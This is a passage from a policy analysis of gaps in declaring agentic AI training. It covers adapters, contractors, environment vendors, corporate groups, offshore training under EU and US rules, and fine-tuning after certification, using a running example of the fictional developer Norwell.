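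A regulator can't fully predict from a list of components what they will do together. The merge by Yuan and colleagues used tools better than its tool specialist, while Feng and colleagues' plain average was worse at customer service than the untrained base. The regulator would still have to test the combinations in use. Testing every possible one isn't realistic, since ten adapters that the system can switch on independently give 1,023 combinations.

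The burden would fall most heavily on developers who use public adapters. A small company might download a free adapter that improves its model's legal German, with only a short description of how it was trained. The company could not work out the rest from the adapter's weights. If the rule required a full entry, it would have to find the original author, train a replacement or do without. Exempting small adapters would ease this burden but could leave reinforcement learning undeclared, since Thinking Machines' results suggest that even a tiny adapter can hold what a reinforcement learning run teaches.

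A more workable compromise would let the company write "training unknown" if it then tests the system, with that adapter loaded, as if the adapter had received agentic training. The tests would still be expensive for a small company and have the weaknesses described earlier, but only companies using adapters with missing records would have to pay for them. The compromise would also reward authors who publish their records. An author could file one entry under the adapter's fingerprint, and every company using the adapter could refer to it. Those companies would be relying on a stranger's account, so the rule would also have to specify who is responsible for a supplier's mistakes.

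## Training done by subsidiaries, contractors and data vendors

An inspector can ask about an adapter because it is a file, but other suppliers contribute to agentic training without leaving any file in the product. A developer can buy practice tasks, copies of office software or recorded examples of good work for its own training runs, or it can pay another company to do the training. Norwell's form missed the contractor's stage, and anyone drafting better wording needs to know how these companies divide the work.

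### Who supplies agentic training

Vendors mainly sell training environments, which usually come with tasks and a grader that scores the model's attempts. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers about this market. One environment they describe is a copy of Excel. A task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

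Several start-ups specialize in training environments. Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in fields such as accounting, customer support and healthcare administration (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Halluminate, which simulates financial work, has nine employees. Its chief executive claims that four of the top five closed-model developers in the United States are paying customers and that annual revenue is running in the mid-eight figures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Mechanize, which focuses on coding, reportedly works with Anthropic (Dataconomy, 2025). Investors have valued Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells copies of workplace software, at $750 million (Palazzolo, *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*).

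Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labeled data and now sell training environments too. Scale AI wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments. Snorkel AI switched from selling software to selling finished datasets and environments, and its annual revenue rate rose from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion*.

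Mercor is among the largest of these suppliers. It recruits lawyers, doctors and other experts to write tasks and judge models' work, and in July 2026 it announced that it was buying Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces. A financial document obtained by The Information put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines among the customers. Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

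Barber and Denain collected these prices, mostly from their interviews:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with a developer | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

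Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each reinforcement learning task. A task at the top of the usual price range therefore costs almost as much as the computing used to train on it, which strengthens the case for reporting cost as well as compute. The proportion is smaller across a whole company. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments over the next year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company used at least $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on environments evenly over the year, they would have cost about 8% as much as that computing.

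Some companies sell what other businesses need to train their own agents. Prime Intellect provides computing and reinforcement learning software, and has raised $130 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Mayfield, a venture capital firm. It also runs an open hub where smaller developers can find ready-made training environments.

Companies in one corporate group can also divide the work by training on a shared base model. One subsidiary could keep the base model while another does the agentic training, and each could then describe its own work accurately without mentioning the other's. The later training can greatly improve a model. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and more reinforcement learning drove all of its models' improvement for 18 months.

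### What each company could truthfully declare

Suppose Norwell's contractor bought 2,000 browser tasks from a vendor, used them to train the adapter, and delivered the file to Norwell. A regulator then asks each company what training it did.

| Company | What it knows | What it may not know | A truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vendor | The tasks, the simulated websites and the graders | Which model practiced on them, or whether any did | "We have not trained a model" |
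| Contractor | The starting weights, the algorithm, the rewards and the compute | Which product the adapter will go into, and how Norwell will describe that product | "We trained an adapter for a client and do not sell AI models" |
| Norwell | The adapter file, the contract and its own test results | How many turns the training allowed, and what earned the reward | "We carried out two training stages, neither of them agentic" |

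All three answers are true, and a regulator that received only Norwell's would have no reason to contact the other two companies. Even with all three, it would need some way to connect the answers, since neither the vendor nor the contractor has named Norwell's product.

A vendor may genuinely not know how a developer uses its environments. Developers use them for reinforcement learning, for testing, or to record successful attempts for a model to imitate. An employee at one environment company told Barber and Denain that reinforcement learning was the main use, with perhaps 10 to 20 times as much demand as testing. But when they asked a founder how much customers used environments for recordings rather than reinforcement learning, the founder said this "would be pretty hard to answer".

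Norwell has a weaker excuse, because it wrote the contractor's brief. It knows that it asked for a model that can use a browser, and it could have asked for the other details of the training. A developer that buys environments and runs the training itself knows nearly everything a regulator would want, because it needs those details to make the training work. For example, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed at a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time. Outsourcing therefore hides the most when the developer outsources the training run as well as the preparation.

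Vendors may also produce the agent's experience themselves. Plato plans to use some of its new funding to run AI agents on real tasks. If a vendor sold recordings of such work, the developer's records would show only a dataset purchase. A form that covers agent transcripts would therefore need a question about whose agent produced them.

### How existing law treats outsourced training

The EU's AI Act puts the duty on the provider, which is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. In the European Commission's example, a company that commissions a model from another company and places it on the market is the provider.

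On that reading, Norwell is the provider of the model with its adapter. The Commission's aggregation rule applies here too, so Norwell would have to cover the contractor's training in its technical documentation and keep the documentation up to date. Norwell's form needed this rule, but the rule doesn't settle how Norwell would get the information, because the contractor isn't a provider and so doesn't have a provider's duty to document the model.

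The words "on behalf of" also leave some cases open. If Norwell had published its base weights, another firm might have trained a browser adapter on its own initiative and sold it to many customers, later including Norwell. That firm would not have been acting for Norwell during the training. It would probably not be a provider in its own right either, because the one-third threshold for outside modifiers would be 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Norwell's model, 28 times what the contractor used. Norwell would have to count the adapter's training compute if it built the adapter into its model, but it is less clear how much it would have to find out about the other firm's methods.

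When deciding who modified a model, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor, and mentions fine-tuning through an online service as a case where it matters. By that measure, a service that trains a model to a client's instructions but keeps the weights might look like the modifier, even though the client chose every task.

The strictest duties in California's SB 53 apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has passed the law's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company's affiliates are the companies it controls, those that control it, and those under the same control.

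Norwell's contractor is an independent business, so it is not an affiliate, and Norwell itself is below the compute threshold. Even if Norwell had passed the threshold and owned the contractor, the affiliate test would combine only their revenue, not their compute or training stages. The test addresses wealthy groups that develop their models in a subsidiary with little revenue, not groups that divide up the training.

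| Who trained the adapter | Norwell's form | European Commission's guidelines | SB 53's affiliate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor, to Norwell's order | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| A subsidiary, to Norwell's order | Arguably missed | Covered | Adds the subsidiary's revenue only |
| A firm that sells the same adapter to many customers | Missed | Unclear | Missed |

Control can be hard to judge from ownership alone. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, but whether that makes Scale an affiliate also depends on facts such as voting rights and board seats. Individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in Halluminate, and insiders from the same three companies have backed another environment builder, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). These personal stakes wouldn't make either vendor an affiliate,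 because they give the investors' employers no control over it.

California still has to settle how it will apply the law, including which companies it should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report. If California decides to count affiliates' training as well as their revenue, that could influence New York and Illinois, which have similar laws.

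### Declarations by the whole corporate group

One remedy is to make the parent company sign for every company it controls. The declaration would list all training that any company in the group did on weights in the product's lineage. SB 53's definition of an affiliate would work here with little change, and a parent can normally order its subsidiaries to hand over their records.

The extra reporting should be modest, because the duty covers only training that contributed to the product. A supermarket group with one AI subsidiary, for example, wouldn't have to report on its shops or on unrelated models. If a subsidiary keeps separate records for a good reason, such as a client's confidentiality, the parent could let it file its entry directly with the regulator, and the parent's declaration could refer to that entry.

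Group-wide declarations would not cover Norwell's actual contractor, which Norwell does not own. They might encourage developers to move agentic training to companies they influence but don't control. Casper and colleagues propose treating formal partners as one developer, which would narrow this gap, but the regulator would then have to decide when a long supply contract becomes a partnership. A wider definition also cannot solve the enforcement problems with affiliates in other countries.

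### Statements that pass along the supply chain

A second remedy would require the developer to obtain statements from all suppliers that trained its weights or provided material for agentic training, whether or not it owns them, and attach those statements to its declaration. Each supplier would in turn collect statements from its own suppliers. The AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems. Article 25 requires the provider and the suppliers of its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

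In Norwell's case, the vendor would describe its browser tasks, including the tools, the maximum number of turns and the form of the reward. It would not have to know which model was trained on them. The contractor would attach the vendor's statement to its own, which would give the algorithm, the compute, and the fingerprints of the starting weights and the finished adapter. Norwell would attach both statements and sign that the list of suppliers was complete. The fingerprints would connect the contractor's file to Norwell's product, which the three separate answers did not do.

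Under this arrangement, suppliers would also be responsible for the contents of their own statements, and Norwell would be responsible for leaving a supplier out or relying on a statement it had good reason to doubt. An inspector could check the list against Norwell's accounts, and Norwell would have to explain any payment to a training contractor with no matching statement. This check would miss free material, such as a public environment or adapter, so Norwell would have to list it separately.

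The first objection is that small firms like Halluminate, which has nine employees, could lose a lot of time to forms if every customer wanted a different one. Letting a vendor write one statement per product and reuse it would solve this. Some vendors already sell the same product to several customers. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that micro1 can sell some of its data this way at gross margins of 80% to 90%. Vendors would also already have most of the information, since they need it to build the product. If a statement took an engineer a week and cost $5,000, that would be 1% to 2% of a $300,000 to $500,000 contract, the range one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described. A statement for custom work on a small contract would cost proportionately more, so the regulator might accept a one-page version.

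Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive environments, and Barber and Denain found that some developers do the work themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A competitor would learn from a list of environments which jobs a developer plans to automate next. To reduce this risk, the statement could describe the kind of tool and the number of turns but not the tasks. Suppliers could file it with the regulator and give the developer only a reference number, and public versions could omit the suppliers' names.

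The regulator would then hold details of the whole industry's plans, which would be a target for theft. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 put customers at risk, although Mercor described the effect on customer data as very limited. Developers could reasonably doubt that a government database would be any safer. If suppliers held the detailed records and filed only digital fingerprints of them, a theft would do less damage. But inspectors would then depend on suppliers to keep the records, and some start-ups will close within a few years. Storing the records in an independent archive would solve this problem, at some extra cost.

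Finally, a supplier might refuse to cooperate. Large developers have enough buying power to insist, since Mercor earned about 91% of its revenue from foundation-model companies. A small developer buying one environment has much less. If its supplier refuses, the rule could allow a "training unknown" entry with extra testing, as for adapters with missing records.

### Duties on training services

A third remedy would regulate the companies that carry out training for clients. Norwell's contractor would have to record each run, including the client's name, the starting and final weights, the tools and the reward, and give these records to the regulator on request or after every run. Of the three remedies, this one depends least on the developer's honesty, because if Norwell left the contractor out of its declaration, the regulator could find the omission in the contractor's own filing.

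The contractor still wouldn't know what Norwell planned to sell, so a rule shouldn't require it to judge whether the adapter turned a supposed tool into an agent. But it can reliably report features of the run, such as the number of turns and whether the simulated tools could change files or send messages. The regulator could compare these with Norwell's declaration.

Reporting every run would swamp the regulator with classroom projects and failed experiments. To reduce the volume, the rule could require services to keep records but report only runs with agentic features on models above some size. The records would also be useful later if a finished product behaved in ways its declared training didn't explain. Clients would worry about secrecy, as they would with supplier statements, and the same protections would apply.

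A harder problem is that the duty might drive training away from the services it covers. Developers can rent ordinary chips and run the software themselves, and a hub of free environments makes this easier. Small clients would pay for compliance through higher prices, while large developers with their own teams would be unaffected. These are good reasons to keep the duty light and not extend it to vendors that sell only tasks. Customers may never train on the tasks they buy, so these vendors could end up reporting training that never happened.

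Requiring developers to pass on their suppliers' statements covers the most for its cost, because it reaches independent contractors and leaves the developer, which chose the suppliers and knows the product, responsible for the complete list. Requiring one signature covering the whole corporate group would add little expense and stop the easiest way of dividing the work, which is among its companies. Inspectors could check the list against records kept by training services, as long as the service is in a country where they can demand to see them.

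## Running training stages in another country

A rule that makes developers collect statements from suppliers does nothing for a training stage to which the rule never applied, and a stage in another country may be one of those. Every law needs a hook, a fact that connects a company or an activity to the country that made the law. A declaration duty could use any of four:

- the place of computing, which covers training on chips inside the country;
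- the developer's establishment, which covers training by companies based in the country, wherever they do it;
- the market, which covers any model that someone offers for sale or use in the country;
- the output, which covers any model whose results people in the country use, even if nobody offers the model itself there.

### Norwell's stages under each hook

Suppose Norwell is based in a country with a tool-only rule and sells its model there. It does the pre-training and the reasoning reinforcement learning at home. The contractor, a foreign company, trains the adapter in its own country. Norwell rents chips abroad for the office software training, and the servers that train the model on live use are abroad too. The table assumes that a market or output duty, once it applies, requires Norwell to declare everything in the product's lineage.

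| Training stage | Place of computing | Establishment | Market | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Reasoning reinforcement learning | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Contractor's tool-use training | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Office software training after certification | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Learning from live use | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |

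If the reporting duty depended on where the computing takes place, Norwell would truthfully report 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no agentic training. This is the same declaration as in the original example, but here the omission results from where the training ran. If the duty depended on where the developer is established, Norwell would also have to report 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of agentic training, but could still leave out the contractor's work unless the rule covered work done on Norwell's behalf.

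The market and output columns match only because Norwell sells its model in its home country. They would differ if the developer were foreign or used the model only internally.

| Case | Place of computing | Establishment | Market | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer trains abroad and sells the model in the country | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Foreign developer runs the model abroad and sends customers in the country only the finished work | Missed | Missed | Arguable | Covered |
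| Foreign developer trains abroad and uses the model only for its own research there | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Domestic developer trains abroad and uses the model only for its own research | Missed | Covered | Missed | Depends on where its staff use the results |

### Why developers train abroad

The best-documented reason for training abroad is access to chips. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips elsewhere. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, according to two people with direct knowledge quoted in The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States moved to restrict the H20, a chip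 that Nvidia sold only in China. The companies usually leased capacity from non-Chinese operators. One operator explained, "You need the best chips to train the most cutting-edge models".

DeepSeek makes a useful comparison. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans, and it trained at home.

The same report shows how the training of one model lineage can be split between two countries. Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data abroad, so customizing a model on a local client's data has to happen in China, even if the earlier stages took place in Malaysia. Agentic training in simulated offices needs little private data, so such a rule probably wouldn't stop companies from running it abroad.

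More recent reports point to the same motive. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was in talks to lease at least 8,000 chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which cites CNBC. Moonshot mainly wanted to run models there but was also interested in training capacity. In November 2026, Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas chips before Washington could tighten its rules, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

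None of these reports gives electricity or copyright as a reason. Both are plausible, since large training runs use a great deal of power and countries differ on whether developers may copy protected works, but reporting that ties a particular run's location to either motive is hard to find. Yew and colleagues argue that firms could move training out of the EU to take advantage of unclear copyright law, but this is a hypothesis about incentives. Nor do the reports suggest that anyone moved training to avoid declaring it, which is unsurprising while nobody has to file a declaration.

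### A US rule based on the customer's headquarters

The American response to this renting shows how a country can write a rule that doesn't depend on where the computing happens, and how vague wording can leave gaps in it. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not specify whether renting out computing time counted. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of AI chips.

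According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that a subsidiary needs a license for advanced chips wherever it operates if its parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rules on renting chips remained unclear until November, when BIS issued an interim rule that took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

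A chip supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in a restricted country. Three features of this rule would be useful in a declaration duty. First, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up capacity across data centers networked to work as one. Dividing the work between linked sites therefore makes no difference. Second, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule applies when the direct customer is based elsewhere but trains models for a restricted company, as Norwell's contractor does. Third, if a data center won't supply information about its customers, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use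 unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

The threshold would work less well for a declaration duty. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. If Norwell's chips reach their 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, each counts for 16,000 units, so 750 chips reach the threshold. At the 10% efficiency assumed earlier, 750 chips could finish the contractor's stage in 11 weeks.

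The rule's legal basis is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it was still waiting for the Senate in mid-November. Yet according to The National Law Review, BIS now maintains that renting computing capacity to Chinese companies has been unlawful since 2023. The Irish Times had described the practice as compliant. A declaration duty could avoid such a dispute by stating from the start that it covers training on rented chips in any country, whether by the developer or on its behalf.

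### The EU's market-based approach

The EU's AI Act already uses three of the four hooks. Under the 2024 wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, it applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. It also applies to deployers (organizations that use AI systems) based in the EU, and the EU AI Act's *Article 2* adds foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. A 2026 regulation amended this article, so a company relying on a detail should check the current text. The Act's reach doesn't depend on where the computing happens, so a provider can't escape the duty to document its model simply by training in Malaysia.

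Recital 22, part of the Act's preamble, says the output hook is meant "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". It says the Act should apply to foreign companies to the extent that they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output. Yew and colleagues doubt that this closes the gap. In their example, a company runs its models outside the EU and gives the results to employees who are also outside the EU, and those employees make decisions that affect people in the EU. The company could argue that only a human decision had entered the EU.

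Courts may not accept such arguments. Google once argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because its conduct took place in the cloud and on remote servers. Yew and colleagues report that the court refused to dismiss the case and focused on the Illinois residents who had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

More importantly for training declarations, the output hook applies to AI systems, whereas the duty to document training applies to providers of general-purpose models. Suppose a foreign Norwell runs its agent abroad, does bookkeeping for French companies and sends them the finished accounts. Under the output hook it would have to follow the Act's rules for AI systems, but it might not have to describe how it trained the model. The European Commission narrows this gap by interpreting "placing on the market" to include using a model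 for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This would probably cover the bookkeeping agent.

### Copyright and training outside the EU

The AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, but it can leave a gap where it relies on laws that apply on a different basis, such as copyright law. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works. But copyright law is territorial and, as *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) explains, mainly governs copying in the country where it happens. A developer that copied European novels onto servers outside the EU could say that it had a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and that this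 law did not cover its copying.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, the copyright duty applies regardless of where the copying for training takes place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that this would include data mining in countries with laxer rules. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the aim as preventing regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a location for its easier rules.

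*All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that the extraterritorial language appears only in the recital, not in Article 53, and that recitals help courts interpret articles but lack the same legal force. A court could use the recital to read the article broadly, or it could decide that a recital can't extend copyright law beyond its normal territory. The question was still open when the paper was written.

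A declaration duty should be easier to defend, because the seller would only have to describe its foreign training, which need not have followed domestic law. Given the copyright dispute, the binding article should probably include the words "wherever the training took place". Foreign secrecy or data laws might still stop a company from handing over some records, but a statement of the number of turns, the tools and the reward would rarely need to include personal data.

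### Countries outside an agreement

Governments could also agree to require the same declarations, but some countries might not join. Scher and Thiergart think that coordination has to be global and broad to reduce catastrophic risks. They focus on verification rather than enforcement, so their proposal deals with outsiders mostly by reducing how many governments need to take part, which export controls could do if they keep AI chips in a few countries. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, partly because only a few companies make the chips and partly because many data centers can now train a model together.

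Congress may help track chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense package. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bills, says they would mean tagging every chip that leaves the United States to show which country it goes to.

Concentrating chips works best against large pre-training runs. Norwell's contractor needed far fewer chips, so a country with one modest data center could host the stage that matters most under a tool-only rule. Member countries would then have to act when the finished model reached their markets. They could refuse to certify a model trained partly in a non-member country unless the developer supplied the same records it would for a domestic stage, or they could allow the "training unknown" entry and require extra testing.

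The November chip rule is a partial precedent for treating some countries differently. It requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chip diversion likely, but exempts recipients with US headquarters if the exporter reports monthly. Stricter treatment would be hard on honest developers in non-member countries, who can't make their governments join. Accepting records directly from those developers would be fairer than rejecting every model trained in those countries.

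### Foreign records and models that never reach the market

Under a market-based duty, Norwell would have to declare the foreign stages, but the regulator might be unable to check what it declared. The EU requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union and to give the Commission's AI Office their technical documentation on request, but the providers write that documentation themselves. If the contractor had allowed forty turns and Norwell declared four, the contractor's logs would show the error, but an EU inspector would need the other country's cooperation to seize them.

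If the contractor refused to provide its logs, the certifier could apply a presumption like the one in the US chip rule and treat the stage as agentic until Norwell proved otherwise. This would put pressure on companies that withhold records, but it wouldn't expose a convincing forgery. To detect one, a regulator would need verification methods such as re-running part of the training. The presumption would also work better for the EU than for a small country. Yew and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to give up EU revenue, but a developer might stop selling in a market that brought in little money.

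A model that its developer never sells is harder to cover. The Commission's interpretation covers some internal uses, but a company that used an agent only for its own research could argue that it had placed nothing on the market. A duty based on establishment would instead cover domestic companies' internal models, including those trained abroad. It could also extend to subsidiaries they control, as tax rules on foreign affiliates do. A duty based on the place of computing would cover a foreign company that trained its internal model on chips in the country. Both duties would need a minimum level of capability or compute so that they didn't apply to every experiment in a university laboratory.

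A foreign company that trains a model abroad and uses it only there would remain outside all four hooks. If it later used that model to teach a product for sale in the country, a market-based declaration could reveal the agentic training if it had to cover teacher models. Until then, only a government with authority over the company or its data centers could require a declaration.

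## Reinforcement learning after certification or release

A duty to declare training that starts when a model reaches the market would cover Norwell's foreign training, but it would not settle when Norwell must file again. A certificate describes the model that the certifier examined. After certification, Norwell trained the model further on office software, using 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.4% of the 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its declaration. The declaration still correctly described the weights the certifier examined, but customers were now using different weights.

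Other parties could also do this later training. Norwell could let a customer train a private version through a paid service. If it published the weights, any firm could download them and continue training without telling anyone. No tool-only rule exists to show how a law might treat these cases, but the EU's AI Act is a close comparison, because the European Commission has published its view of how later training affects a developer's duties.

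### The developer's own updates

Under the European Commission's aggregation rule, described earlier, the original developer's later training counts as part of the same model, even after release. The Commission's reason is that developers now train small models on the output of large ones, store weights in more compact formats and merge one set of weights with another, so it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

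The European Commission's April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), would have treated a large enough update by the same company as a distinct model. The threshold was about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the documentation duties that all providers have and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. Norwell's office training would have created a new model for the documentation duties but not for the systemic-risk duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, confirms that under the final version a provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model.

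Under the lifecycle rule, Norwell cannot restart the count from zero by calling its update "version 2". It must also keep its technical documentation current for as long as the model is in use. Because the model passed 10²⁵ FLOP, Norwell must assess the model's risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

But Norwell only has to show the AI Office that documentation on request. It could add the office training to its file the same week, and officials might not read the entry for a year. Norwell could even use the words "same model" to argue that the model's certificate still covers it. A tool-only rule would therefore need the lifecycle rule to determine which training belongs in the declaration, and a separate rule to determine when the certificate expires.

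The European Commission's guidelines already contain something like the second rule. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again if any of the facts behind that decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. A tool certificate could work the same way. It would list the facts it depends on, such as "no training stage rewarded the model for completing tasks with tools", and Norwell would have to notify the certifier as soon as one of them stopped being true.

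### Customers who train through a paid service

In a fine-tuning service, the customer typically supplies the tasks and a way of scoring them, the developer runs the training on its servers, and the customer can use the resulting private version but doesn't receive the weights. Norwell would keep control of the weights, so it could well count as the modifier under the Commission's approach. The lifecycle rule would then apply, and Norwell's documentation would have to cover training that its customer designed. If the customer counted as the modifier instead, it would have provider duties only if its training exceeded a compute threshold, and hardly any customer's would.

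In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, legal academics Hacker and Holweg argue against making the original developer responsible for other people's modifications, because it often will not, and must not, know about them. This argument is strong for downloaded weights but weaker when the developer runs the training as a service. Norwell might have promised not to read a customer's data, but its servers would still record how many turns each attempt took, which tools the model could call and when the reward arrived. Norwell could report these without revealing the tasks.

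A compute threshold would not help here, because a customer who used 10²² FLOP to train a private version would add only 0.02% to the certified model's training compute. The simplest arrangement is for the certificate to cover only the version the certifier examined, and for any customer's version that has had agentic training to have a separate entry.

### The one-third rule for outside firms

The European Commission considers an outside firm that modifies a model to be a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fallback applies.

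| What the modifier knows | Threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The original compute, or enough to estimate it | A third of that compute | 1.4 × 10²⁵ for Norwell's model |
| Neither, and the original has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Neither, and the original has no systemic risk | A third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |

The fallback figures are normally stricter than the real one, so firms have a good reason to work out the original compute. They may have to do this without the developer's help, because developers who release a model free of charge under a free and open-source license don't have to document it for regulators or for the companies that build on it, unless the model has systemic risk.

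A firm that crosses the threshold only has to document the modification, including the new training data, and doesn't have to redo the original developer's paperwork. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to have it too, and the firm must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. A description of the modification would give a regulator most of what it wants for a tool-only rule, but few firms would have to write one.

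A firm that downloaded Norwell's weights and repeated the office training would use 10²⁴ FLOP, one-fourteenth of the threshold. Under the April draft, it would have had the general duties of a provider, because the draft set the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP regardless of the original model's size. The final threshold for Norwell's model is more than 4,000 times higher. The Commission explains that training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fair threshold has to grow with the model. The test therefore depends mostly on the amount of data. For a model of Norwell's size, a third of the original compute corresponds to ordinary training on nearly 6 trillion tokens. The hundred agent episodes that Yang and colleagues' software model needed would total about 5 million tokens, using the earlier assumption about episode length.

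The European Commission says it set the threshold high to support innovation, so that most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. That aim is sensible for copyright summaries and general documentation, but it does not suit a rule about agency, because a modifier can add agency with very little data.

### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose three firms train Norwell's published weights one after another, each using 10²⁵ FLOP and each starting from the previous firm's version.

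| Firm | Compute behind the weights it receives | One-third threshold | Its own compute | Total added since Norwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 24% |
| Second | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 48% |
| Third | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 71% |

None of the firms crosses the threshold, and if each one treats the version it received as the original, the threshold rises each time. Measuring every firm against Norwell's release would keep the threshold at 1.4 × 10²⁵, but they would all still be below it.

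The guidelines compare "the training compute used for the modification" with the original model's training compute separately for each modifier, so the three firms' compute is not added together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether even one modifier's successive changes count together, and advises firms to keep a running total in case they do.

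The April draft partly addressed this. If the original model was below 10²⁵ FLOP and a modifier's own compute brought the total above that figure, the modifier would have had the systemic-risk duties, provided it could reasonably be expected to know the original model's compute. For example, a firm that added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ would have been covered. Under the final text, the same firm is below the threshold because it used only 22% as much compute as the original model. Hacker and Holweg praised the sum test because it kept companies from escaping these duties by splitting development among several firms. The test would not have affected the three firms in the table, since Norwell's model was above 10²⁵ from the start.

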